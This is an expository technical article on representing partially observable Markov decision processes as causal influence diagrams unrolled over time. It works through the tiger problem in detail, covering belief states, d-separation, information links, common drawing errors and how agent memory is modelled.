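# Representing partially observed decision problems as causal influence diagrams unrolled over time

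## Partially observed decision problems and influence diagrams

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it can only partly observe. For example, a robot in an office building full of identical corridors has to move even though its sensors only narrow down its location. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for chance events, decisions and the utilities the agent is trying to maximise, and arrows for cause and effect. A POMDP can be represented as a CID unrolled over time by drawing the variables of a single time step, repeating the drawing for every step and joining the copies with arrows.

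The POMDP is the form to use for computation. The influence diagram omits the numerical values and shows only which variables depend on which. This is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a given observation could ever be useful to the agent, that would otherwise require a new calculation for every set of values.

### The parts of a POMDP

The model comes from control theory. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the control of a random process whose state the controller does not fully know. Operations researchers developed the methods further, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought them into artificial intelligence. Their POMDP has seven parts:

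- a finite set of states of the world;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a finite set of observations;
- an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in state s′;
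- a discount factor γ, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives (with γ = 1, all rewards count equally).

The model also includes a probability distribution over the starting state. "Markov" refers to an assumption about T and R: given the present state and action, earlier states and actions do not affect the next state or the reward.

Each time step follows a fixed order. The world is in state Sₜ, the agent makes its decision Dₜ and earns the reward Rₜ, the world moves to Sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives the observation Oₜ₊₁ before its next decision. The model represents actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way. Looking around, for example, is an action that leaves the state unchanged and tends to produce an informative observation. It may also reduce the agent's reward, in which case the agent has to weigh that loss against what it learns.

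*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) distinguishes the system trajectory, which is the sequence of actual states and actions, from the observable history, which contains only observations and actions. At decision t the history is (d₁, o₂, d₂, …, dₜ₋₁, oₜ). The agent's reward depends on the trajectory, including things it cannot see, but it must choose its actions using only the history. Its policy therefore assigns to each history an action, or a probability distribution over actions.

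At one extreme, the observation always equals the state, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) and the agent needs to know only the current state. At the other, the agent receives the same observation whatever happens, so it can do no better than follow a fixed sequence of actions chosen in advance.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen for the tiger. Listening carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes hears the tiger behind the wrong door. After the agent opens a door, it receives its reward or penalty, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random, and the problem continues.

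| Action | Reward, tiger on the left | Reward, tiger on the right | Tiger's next position | Next sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | unchanged | from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | left or right, 0.5 each | left or right, 0.5 each |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | left or right, 0.5 each | left or right, 0.5 each |

In the version with three decisions and no discounting, the agent aims to maximize the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + R₃. The tiger starts on the left or the right with equal probability. The agent hears nothing before the first decision, O₂ before the second, and O₃ before the third. A sound after the third decision would come too late to use. An agent that always knew where the tiger was would collect a total reward of 30.

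Whether the agent also sees its rewards makes no difference, because listening gives a reward of −1 wherever the tiger is, and the reward for opening a door shows only where the tiger was before it was randomly relocated.

Researchers still use the problem as a test. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, keeps the same probabilities and rewards, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a limit of 20 steps.

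### Belief states

Histories multiply fast. With three actions and two sounds, the agent can arrive at its second decision with any of 6 histories and at its third with any of 36. A belief state condenses the history into what matters for the future: a probability distribution b over the states, given everything the agent has done and observed. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

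b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives the probability of each new state before the new observation. The factor Z then multiplies each of these by the probability of the agent's observation in that state. The denominator is the total of these products over all s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

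In the tiger problem the belief is a single number, the probability b that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The products for left and right are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the new belief is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85. A second sound from the left would give products of 0.7225 and 0.0225 and raise the belief to 0.97. A second sound from the right would instead make both products 0.1275 and return the belief to 0.5. Opening a door also returns it to 0.5, whatever the agent knew before. The 36 histories at the third decision therefore lead to only five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

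The belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, which means that once the agent has it, knowing more about the past would not tell it more about the present state or raise its expected reward. An optimal policy can therefore map beliefs to actions. This depends on the agent computing the belief with the correct transition and observation probabilities. If the agent is wrong about how reliable its hearing is, its belief will not match the true odds.

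Remembering only the most probable state is not enough to choose the best action. Opening the right-hand door has expected reward 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. The tiger is probably on the left both at b = 0.6 and at b = 0.99, but opening the right door loses 34 on average in the first case and gains 8.9 in the second. On the last decision, only the immediate reward matters, so opening the right door is better than listening, which has a certain reward of −1, once b exceeds 0.9. One sound from the left raises b only to 0.85, but two raise it above 0.9.

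### Influence diagrams

Influence diagrams developed separately, in decision analysis, which helps people and organisations make hard choices. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, present them as descriptions that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. Pearl (2005), who did much to develop graphical models of probability and causation, argues in a retrospective also titled *Influence Diagrams* that the early version had only a mild influence on automated reasoning. He attributes this to its lack of formal foundations, including an explicit way to encode which variables are independent.

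The definition in use for CIDs is that of Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A CID is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The nodes with arrows into a node are its *parents*. The nodes are of three types:

- Chance nodes stand for variables that the agent does not set directly. In the tiger problem these are the tiger's positions and the sounds.
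- Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, here D₁, D₂ and D₃.
- Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise, here the rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the parent influences it. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, and the decision may depend only on the variables that have one. An information link from O₂ to D₂ lets the agent use the first sound when it makes its second decision. The diagram expresses partial observability by having no link from the tiger's position S₂ to D₂.

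To get from the graph to a full model, one supplies for each chance and utility node a probability distribution given its parents, P(x | pa_X). Decision nodes get none, because the choice belongs to the agent. A policy fills the gap with a distribution π(d | pa_D) for each decision node, which gives the probability of each choice d given the values of that decision's parents. The product of all these distributions is the joint distribution over every variable in the diagram. The value of the policy is then the expected sum of the utilities,

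V(π) = E[ Σ U | π ],

and an optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible. For the tiger problem it is the same quantity as the POMDP's expected total reward. With discounting, one multiplies the utility at step t by γᵗ⁻¹.

Because the model contains no distribution for the decisions, one can add or remove an information link without changing the model's parameters. The value of the information is the difference between the best achievable values with and without the link.

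### d-separation

Two variables can be dependent even if no arrow joins them, and learning the value of a third variable can remove or create dependence. *d-separation* is a test for this that uses only the graph. It is based on what happens at the middle node in each of three small patterns.

- **Chain: position → sound → door.** Let the agent listen once and then open the door on the side away from the sound. Anyone who sees which door it opens learns something about where the tiger was. Anyone who already knows the sound learns nothing more from the door. Knowing the middle node blocks the connection.
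- **Fork: first sound ← position → second sound.** Let the agent listen twice while the tiger stays put. If the first sound comes from the left, the second does so with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, where it would otherwise have been 0.5. Given the tiger's position, the first sound makes no difference to the second. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the connection.
- **Collider: position → reward ← door.** Let the agent open a door at random. Its choice then carries no information about the tiger. But given that the reward was 10, the choice of the left door means that the tiger was on the right. At a collider the connection is blocked until one learns the middle node, or something further down the arrows from it, such as a written record of the reward.

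Let Z be a set of variables whose values are known. Z blocks a path between X and Y if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

Everitt and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier proofs, that if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z whatever probabilities are assigned to the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent given Z, but the problem at hand may have different probabilities. In the tiger problem, for example, the graph has an arrow from the tiger's position to the next sound, but after the agent opens a door, that sound is random and independent of the tiger's position. The graph alone can therefore show that an observation is useless, but showing that one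 is useful also requires the probabilities.

### What makes the diagram causal

The test for independence does not require arrows to run from cause to effect. Suppose the agent listens once. The arrow can run from the tiger's position to the sound, with probability 0.85 that the sound comes from the tiger's side. It can also run from the sound to the position, with probability 0.5 for each sound and 0.85 that the tiger is on the side the sound came from. Both versions give the same joint distribution, and an ordinary influence diagram may use either.

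The two drawings give different predictions when someone intervenes. An *intervention* changes the mechanism that produces one variable and leaves every other mechanism as it was. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) distinguishes a hard intervention, written do(X = x), which fixes the variable at a value regardless of its parents, from a soft intervention, which replaces its mechanism with another that may still respond to them. A loudspeaker that always growls on the left is a hard intervention on the sound. Normally, after a growl on the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, but if the loudspeaker produced the growl, the probability stays at 0.5. The drawing with the arrow from position to sound gives this answer, while the one with the arrow from sound to position incorrectly gives 0.85.

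Making the hearing less reliable is a soft intervention, since the sound still depends on the tiger's location, but more weakly. Kaelbling and colleagues tried this in the discounted, infinite-horizon version of the problem. When the hearing is right 85% of the time, the best policy listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. At 65%, the required difference is five.

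An influence diagram is causal when its arrows predict the effects of interventions, so a change imposed on a variable can affect its descendants but not its ancestors. This causal reading comes from Pearl's work on causal graphs. Earlier writers on influence diagrams often required it only downstream of the decisions, whereas a CID requires it for the whole environment. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for drawing one: there should be a directed path from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y.

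Decision analysts had used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when training has optimised it for a given objective. The 2019 paper on safety frameworks shows an MDP and a POMDP as CIDs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, state that a POMDP can be seen as a CID unrolled over time. The variables the agent observes become parents of its decisions, the reward function becomes a utility node, and the remaining state variables become chance nodes without information links. They assume that a finite set of variables describes the state, that the agent observes the same subset of them exactly at every step, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time. The tiger problem meets the second assumption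 if the sound is counted as part of the state, because the agent hears the sound exactly and the error occurs in the step from the tiger's position to the sound.

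## How to draw one time step and repeat it over time

The nodes that belong to one time step form a *time slice*. The unrolled diagram repeats this slice up to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards count. The modeller chooses which arrows to draw within a slice and from one slice to the next, and the copying is then mechanical.

### The procedure

1. List the variables of one step: the state Sₜ, the observation Oₜ, the decision Dₜ and the reward Rₜ. A state with several parts, such as a robot's location and whether it is carrying coffee, can have one node for each part.
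2. Draw one slice. The usual shapes are circles for chance nodes, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Draw an arrow from Sₜ to Oₜ, because the state affects what the agent observes.
3. Join the slice to the next with arrows from Sₜ and Dₜ to Sₜ₊₁. If the action also affects what the agent observes, add an arrow from Dₜ to Oₜ₊₁. Because of the Markov assumption, none of these arrows skips a slice.
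4. Mark the information links. Dₜ has one from Oₜ, and one from each earlier observation and decision that the agent remembers. It has none from Sₜ.
5. Attach the utilities, with an arrow into Rₜ from each variable that the reward function takes as an input.
6. Fix the horizon n. Copy the slice up to step n, give S₁ a starting distribution, and leave out any node after the last decision that affects no reward.

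Step 5 assumes that the agent's total utility is a sum of amounts that each depend on one step. Some goals fit this form only after variables are added to the state. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that should have the workplace tidy soon after nine o'clock and should not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. The robot's location and the present condition of the office are not enough to score either goal. Adding the clock time and the mail's waiting time to the state solves the problem but increases the number of states.

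### From the parts of the POMDP to the parts of the diagram

In the mapping below, a node's *table* is its probability distribution for each combination of its parents' values.

| Part of the POMDP | Part of the diagram |
|---|---|
| State at step t | Chance node Sₜ, with no link to a decision |
| Action at step t | Decision node Dₜ |
| Observation at step t | Chance node Oₜ, with a link to Dₜ |
| Starting distribution | Table for S₁, which has no parents |
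| Transition function T | Arrows from Sₜ and Dₜ to Sₜ₊₁, and the table for Sₜ₊₁ |
| Observation function Z | Arrows from Sₜ₊₁ and Dₜ to Oₜ₊₁, and the table for Oₜ₊₁ |
| Reward function R | Utility node Rₜ, with arrows from Sₜ and Dₜ |
| Discount factor γ | Factor γᵗ⁻¹ on the utility at Rₜ |
| Policy | A distribution over Dₜ for each combination of its parents' values |

Let hₜ be the history at decision t, and suppose that each decision has information links from all of it. Multiplying the tables and the policy together gives the probability of a complete run:

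P(s₁, d₁, s₂, o₂, d₂, …, sₙ, oₙ, dₙ) = P(s₁) π(d₁) × ∏ₜ₌₂ⁿ T(sₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁, sₜ) Z(sₜ, dₜ₋₁, oₜ) π(dₜ | hₜ)

Each slice after the first contributes three factors, one each for the new state, the observation and the decision (the policy factor). Without the policy factors, the product of the remaining factors is the distribution of the chance variables for a given sequence of decisions. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) defines the model in this form, with a total utility equal to the sum of the utility nodes.

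The POMDP generates runs with these same probabilities. Under any policy, every run therefore has the same probability and total reward in both models, so the expected total reward is also the same. If both models allow the same policies, their highest achievable expected totals are equal. Omitting some of the agent's information links from the diagram allows fewer policies, so the highest expected total can only stay the same or fall, while adding links the agent doesn't have allows more policies and can only keep it the same or raise it.

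The tiger problem shows the calculation. Take the policy that listens twice, opens the door away from the tiger if both sounds came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. The runs in which the tiger is on the left are:

| Sounds | Probability | Total utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.36125 | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 | 2.89 |
| One of each | 2 × 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −0.3825 |
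| Right, right | 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125 | −1 − 1 − 100 = −102 | −1.1475 |

The products add up to 1.36. The runs with the tiger on the right contribute the same amount, so the policy's value is 2.72.

Kaelbling and colleagues calculate the value of a policy differently, with a *policy tree*. The first action is at the top of the tree, and each possible observation leads to a branch that starts with the next action. They calculate from the last actions back to the first. Suppose the tiger is on the left. After a first sound from the left, the second listen and what follows are worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35. After a first sound from the right, they are worth −1 + 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × (−100) = −16.85. The whole tree is then worth −1 + 0.85 × 7.35 + 0.15 × (−16.85) = 2.72, and its value is the same with the tiger on the right.

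To find the best policy, one replaces the fixed decisions with maximisations. Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2011), in *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities*, write the solution of an influence diagram as an alternating series of maximisations and sums. For the tiger problem the series is

max over d₁, Σ over o₂, max over d₂, Σ over o₃, max over d₃, Σ over s₁, s₂, s₃,

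applied to the product of the starting distribution and the T and Z factors, multiplied by R(s₁, d₁) + R(s₂, d₂) + R(s₃, d₃). The order matters. A decision can respond to the variables whose sums stand to its left, but not to those on its right. The tiger's positions are on the far right because the agent never sees them. The result is 2.72, so the policy above is optimal. With the sum for each position moved to the left of the decision at the same step, the result would be 30, the total for an agent that always knows where the tiger is.

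### Choosing the arrows

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on safety frameworks gives three diagrams that can serve as templates. In the MDP diagram, each state and action point to the next state, each state points to its reward, and each decision has one information link, from the current state. Links from earlier states would also be correct, but an optimal policy doesn't need them when the agent knows the transition and reward functions. The diagram for an unknown MDP adds hidden nodes for what the agent does not know about those functions. The POMDP diagram adds observation nodes and replaces the information links from states with links from past observations and rewards.

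The tiger problem does not quite fit the POMDP diagram, in which each observation depends only on the current state. The sound matches the tiger's side with probability 0.85 after the agent listens, but 0.5 after it opens a door. A probability table for Oₜ that depends only on the tiger's position cannot contain both numbers, so the diagram needs an arrow from Dₜ₋₁ to Oₜ.

The simpler version suits a sensor that works the same way whatever the agent does, such as a camera that is always on. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses this version to define POMDPs. The arrow from the action belongs in any problem where the agent chooses when to look. For example, the office robot has a "checkmail" action that changes nothing in the world. If the robot is in the mailroom, the action reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is mail and 0.05 when there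 is none. Anywhere else, it always reports no mail.

One can also keep the simpler diagram and put the previous action into the state. The tiger problem would then have four states, one for each combination of the tiger's position and whether the agent's last action was listening or opening a door. Boutilier and colleagues let the observation depend on the previous state as well. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this adds no expressive power, because a larger state can represent the same dependence.

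Leaving out the arrow can distort the solution, but the error may not show up in a short problem. Suppose the sound matches the tiger's side with probability 0.85 after every action. With three decisions, the best total is still 2.72, because the agent opens a door only at the last decision, when no later sound can help it. With five decisions, the best total rises from 3.61 to 6.44, because the agent now opens a door earlier and each time gets a clue about the tiger's new position without having to listen.

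In the 2019 diagrams, the reward depends on the state alone. This suits tasks in which the agent is rewarded for conditions in the world, such as a clean floor, however they came about. In the tiger problem, the reward depends on both the position and the action, so Rₜ needs both as parents. For the reward to depend on the state alone, the state would have to include the outcome of the last action (listened, found the prize or met the tiger). Each reward would then come one slice later, and the three-decision problem would need a fourth slice for the third decision's reward.

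Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, define it as R(s, a, s′) and average over the next state when they need the expected immediate reward:

R(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

Replacing the reward by this average leaves the value of every policy unchanged, provided the agent learns nothing from the reward itself, but it removes the arrow from Sₜ₊₁ to Rₜ. If a robot gets its reward by arriving at a charger, that arrow is worth keeping because it shows that the action affects the reward through the robot's new location.

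Whether the agent sees its rewards is a separate choice. The 2019 POMDP diagram has links from past rewards because a reward can reveal something about the hidden state. For example, if the tiger stayed where it was after the agent opened a door, the agent could infer the tiger's location from a reward of −100 or +10. These links belong in the diagram if the agent receives rewards while it acts, but not if it was trained beforehand and now runs a fixed policy without a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent still acts as if it were optimising the reward from training.

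In the definition that Pralet and colleagues use, utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. So to show that the agent sees a reward, one adds a chance node that copies the reward, then draws the information link from that node.

### One state node or several

A single node Sₜ is enough to define the model, but dividing the state into several nodes can make the tables much smaller. The office robot's state has six parts, including its location and whether it has coffee, which give 400 possible states. A single transition table for moving counterclockwise has 400² = 160,000 entries. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same action with 66 numbers by using one node for each part and drawing arrows only where one part affects another. A policy that also delivers coffee creates more dependencies and requires 118 numbers.

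Dividing the state may require arrows within a slice. In one version of the example, the robot has a 0.3 chance of spilling its coffee when it leaves the hallway. If it spills the coffee while carrying mail, it has a 0.5 chance of losing the mail too. Even someone who knew the whole previous state would learn something about the mail from seeing whether the coffee was gone, so the new slice needs an arrow from the coffee node to the mail node. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a similar case in which robots search a house for an object such as a remote control. Whether a robot detects the object depends on the robot's current location, so the arrow starts at its location in the same slice.

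More nodes also make a diagram harder to read, and Everitt and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. One can sometimes leave out a variable by averaging over it, but this does not work for every common cause. The tiger's position, for example, has to stay in the diagram. If it were removed, the two sounds the agent hears when it listens twice would still be correlated, so the diagram would need another way to connect them. An arrow from the first sound to the second would produce the correlation, but it would also imply that playing a growl through a loudspeaker at step 2 changes what the tiger does at step 3.

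### Unknown parameters

An agent may know the form of its environment without knowing all the probabilities. In the diagram for an unknown MDP, a hidden parameter node Θᵀ points to every state after the first, and a hidden parameter node Θᴿ points to every reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction. Each hidden node needs its own probability distribution, and the decisions need links from past states, actions and rewards, because these are the agent's evidence about the parameters.

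The construction also works for a sensor of unknown accuracy. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem does not know whether its hearing is right 85% or 65% of the time, and considers both equally likely. A chance node Θ with these two values and arrows to O₂ and O₃ represents this uncertainty. If the agent listens twice, the two sounds agree with probability 0.745 when its hearing is 85% accurate and 0.545 when it is 65% accurate. Two matching sounds therefore raise the probability that its hearing is 85% accurate from 0.5 to 0.745 / (0.745 + 0.545) = 0.58.

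A POMDP can instead include the parameter in its hidden state. The tiger problem then has four states, one for each combination of position and hearing, and the hearing part never changes. Everitt and colleagues recommend this in the 2019 paper because it leaves the POMDP diagram unchanged. The advantage of a separate node is that it shows that one unchanging cause affects every sound, which a reader of the four-state version can learn only from the transition table. Each policy has the same value in both versions.

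### An algorithm for the conversion

Ceriscioli and Mohan give an algorithm, POMDPtoCID, for converting a POMDP into a causal influence diagram. It is meant for POMDPs with unknown transition functions, so it draws only the parts of the diagram that follow from the rest of the POMDP's description. It also assumes that everything the agent observes is part of the state.

A noisy sensor meets this assumption once its reading counts as part of the state. In the tiger problem the state becomes a pair, the tiger's position and the sound, and its transition probability is the product of the two old functions:

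P(s′, o′ | s, o, a) = T(s, a, s′) × Z(s′, a, o′)

The old sound o does not appear on the right-hand side, so it affects what happens next only through the agent. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, state that this loses no generality, because any such model with observations outside the state has an equivalent one with the observations inside it.

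The algorithm works on two consecutive steps, t − 1 and t. Applied to steps 2 and 3 of the tiger problem, its ten lines do the following:

| Line | Operation | Tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the decision node Dₜ, with the POMDP's actions as its options | D₃: listen, open left, open right |
| 2 | Add the previous decision Dₜ₋₁ as a chance node | D₂ |
| 3 | Go through the state variables one by one | Position, sound |
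| 4 | Add a chance node for the variable at each of the two steps | S₂, S₃, O₂, O₃ |
| 5 | Check whether the agent observes the variable | Yes for the sound, no for the position |
| 6 | If so, draw an arrow from it to the decision at the same step | O₂ → D₂, O₃ → D₃ |
| 7 | Define the utility by looking up the reward for each combination of state and action | Six rewards |
| 8 | Add the utility node | R₃ |
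| 9 | Draw an arrow from Dₜ to the utility node | D₃ → R₃ |
| 10 | Return the graph | Seven nodes, three arrows |

Line 2 looks odd because D₂ is a decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan intend the graph for a second algorithm, which learns the missing arrows from an agent's choices and allows only one decision and one utility. They therefore treat the earlier decision as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, and drop the earlier reward. The fixed policy must be *faithful*, meaning it creates no independence beyond what the graph implies. A policy that always chooses to listen at step 2, regardless of what was heard, is not faithful, because it makes D₂ independent of O₂ despite the arrow between them.

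The diagram still lacks the arrow from S₃ to R₃, which follows from line 7 because the reward depends on the tiger's position. We can read the remaining causal arrows directly from the functions T and Z: S₂ → S₃, D₂ → S₃, S₂ → O₂, S₃ → O₃ and D₂ → O₃.

Lines 5 and 6 also link each decision only to the current observation. In the tiger problem, D₃ would be linked to the second sound but not the first, so the policy worth 2.72 would be unavailable. Reproducing the POMDP's value requires adding the links from the earlier sound and decisions, or including a summary of the past in the observed variables.

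### Discounting, infinite diagrams and the two-slice form

Boutilier and colleagues mention two reasons for discounting. An earlier reward may be worth more because the agent can invest it, or the process may have a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, as when a robot breaks down. The diagram can represent the second reason explicitly with a chance node in each slice that records whether the process is still running. This node has an arrow to its copy in the next slice and another to the reward, which is zero once the process has stopped. The probability that the process is still running at step t is γᵗ⁻¹, so the expected total reward is the same as with discounting.

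Influence diagrams usually have a last step, though a POMDP may not. *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables* (2024) notes that a diagram with finitely many steps represents a finite-horizon POMDP. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues accept this limit to avoid technical complications, and observe that the number of steps can be very large. They draw three steps because that is enough to show how one step affects later ones while keeping the diagram readable.

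With discounting, a finite diagram can approximate the infinite problem as closely as needed if it is long enough, and the length required depends on γ. With γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 10 per step, the discounted total from any step on is at most 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. Rewards after step n add at most 200 × 0.95ⁿ to the overall total, which is about 72 for a diagram with 20 slices and 1.2 for one with 100.

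Alternatively, one can define the diagram as infinite, as Ceriscioli and Mohan do in the 2026 paper. Nobody can draw it in full, but a compact form with two slices contains everything needed to generate it. For the tiger problem the compact form has five nodes, Sₜ, Dₜ, Rₜ, Sₜ₊₁ and Oₜ₊₁, and six arrows:

- from Sₜ and Dₜ to Rₜ;
- from Sₜ and Dₜ to Sₜ₊₁;
- from Sₜ₊₁ and Dₜ to Oₜ₊₁.

A starting distribution and a rule for the information links complete the description. Oliehoek and colleagues make the same connection starting from the POMDP, whose two-slice network produces an influence diagram when unrolled over time.

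The compact form requires the transition rules to be the same at every step, a property called *time-homogeneity*. Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 paper gives the example of a farm where each step is a day and the agent controls the irrigation. Irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. A diagram made by copying two slices from the rainy season would have no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture, which would be wrong for the rest of the year.

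One remedy is to add the season to the state and draw an arrow from it to soil moisture. The rule "water raises moisture in the dry season only" is the same every day, so two slices are enough again. If the changes repeat in a cycle, another option is to draw a separate pair of slices for each part of the cycle. If the numbers change but the arrows stay the same, the two-slice graph remains correct, but each step needs its own tables.

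Time-homogeneity applies to the environment but not to the policy. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. At the last decision, it should open the right door, for an expected reward of 6.68. With two decisions left, it should listen once more, for an expected total of 6.62, because opening the door first and then listening would give only 5.68. The information links also change from step to step because the history grows, so the two-slice form can show them as a fixed set of arrows only if the agent's memory has a fixed size.

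### The complete tiger diagram

The three-decision tiger problem has 11 nodes: five chance nodes, three decisions and three utilities. The version below includes information links from the whole history.

| Node | Type | Parents | Table or options |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Chance | None | Left or right, 0.5 each |
| D₁ | Decision | None | Listen, open left, open right |
| R₁ | Utility | S₁, D₁ | −1 for listening, +10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger |
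| S₂ | Chance | S₁, D₁ | Same as S₁ after listening, otherwise 0.5 each |
| O₂ | Chance | S₂, D₁ | Matches S₂ with probability 0.85 after listening, otherwise 0.5 |
| D₂ | Decision | D₁, O₂ | As for D₁ |
| R₂ | Utility | S₂, D₂ | As for R₁ |
| S₃ | Chance | S₂, D₂ | Same as S₂ after listening, otherwise 0.5 each |
| O₃ | Chance | S₃, D₂ | Matches S₃ with probability 0.85 after listening, otherwise 0.5 |
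| D₃ | Decision | D₁, O₂, D₂, O₃ | As for D₁ |
| R₃ | Utility | S₃, D₃ | As for R₁ |

The diagram has 20 arrows. Six are information links, two into D₂ and four into D₃. The other 14 are causal, with four into the later positions, four into the sounds and six into the rewards. The diagram has no O₁ because the agent hears nothing before its first decision. A problem with an initial observation would need a node O₁ whose only parent is S₁, since no action comes before it.

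### Common errors

Some drawing errors make the graph invalid, while others produce a valid diagram of a different problem. Solving a small case can often reveal the second kind.

- A link from each position Sₜ to the decision Dₜ lets the agent see the tiger. The best total jumps from 2.72 to 30.
- A link from Oₜ₊₁ to Dₜ gives the agent a sound before it has chosen the action that produces it. Together with the arrow from Dₜ to Oₜ₊₁ it forms a loop, which a CID does not allow.
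- If Rₜ depends on Sₜ₊₁ instead of Sₜ, the reward for opening a door depends on where the tiger goes afterwards. Opening either door then costs 45 on average, whatever the agent has heard, and the best it can do is listen three times for a total of −3.
- Without the arrow from Dₜ to Sₜ₊₁, the tiger must follow the same rule after every action. If it always stays put, the agent can collect the same prize repeatedly. The best total for three decisions is still 2.72, but for four it is 7.44 instead of 2.42.
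- A position S₄ and a sound O₄ after the last decision do no harm, but no arrow leads from them to a reward. Deleting them leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

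## What the agent remembers and how that changes the best policy

An information link from one time slice to a later one represents memory. In the tiger diagram, the link from O₂ to D₃ means that the agent remembers at its third decision what it heard before its second decision. The links from D₁ to D₂, from D₁ to D₃ and from D₂ to D₃ mean that it remembers its own actions. Erasing all four links doesn't change the tiger, the doors or the sounds, but it lowers the best achievable total from 2.72 to −3.

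### Four ways to draw memory

With *perfect recall*, every decision has information links from all earlier decisions and from everything the agent observed when making them. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (Liu and Ihler, 2012) expresses this as a condition on parents. When the decisions are in time order, each one has as parents every earlier decision and all the parents of those decisions. The tiger diagram meets this condition because D₂ has the parents D₁ and O₂, and D₃ has both of these plus D₂ and the new sound O₃.

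Papers differ on whether to draw these links. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams* (Hansen, 2021) follows an older convention in which a link into one decision also counts for all later decisions, and omits the later links to keep the diagram simple. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) follows the convention for causal influence diagrams, in which every link is drawn and a missing link means that the agent has forgotten. A tiger diagram whose only information links are O₂ → D₂ and O₃ → D₃ is therefore worth 2.72 under the first convention and −3 under the second.

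At the opposite extreme from perfect recall, each decision has a link only from the current observation. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduced limited-memory influence diagrams to cover such cases. Its example is a pig breeder who gets a test result for each pig every month but keeps no records, so the breeder chooses treatment knowing only the latest result and the pig's age. The paper also mentions teams whose members cannot tell each other everything they have seen. Nilsson (2013) notes that any ordinary influence diagram can be redrawn as a limited-memory diagram, but the reverse does not hold in general.

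A *memory node* Mₜ can represent an agent that remembers only part of its history. It has arrows from Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁ and Oₜ, and an information link to Dₜ. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, describes such an agent by two functions. A policy maps the current memory to an action, and an update computes the new memory from the old memory, the action and the observation. If the update appends each action and observation to a list, the memory is the full history.

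A *belief node* Bₜ has the same arrows as a memory node. Its conditional probability table puts probability 1 on the belief obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the previous belief, the action and the observation.

All four options are memory nodes with different update rules. The table below compares them for the tiger problem with three decisions. A *decision context* is one combination of values of a decision's parents, and the policy has to specify an action for each context.

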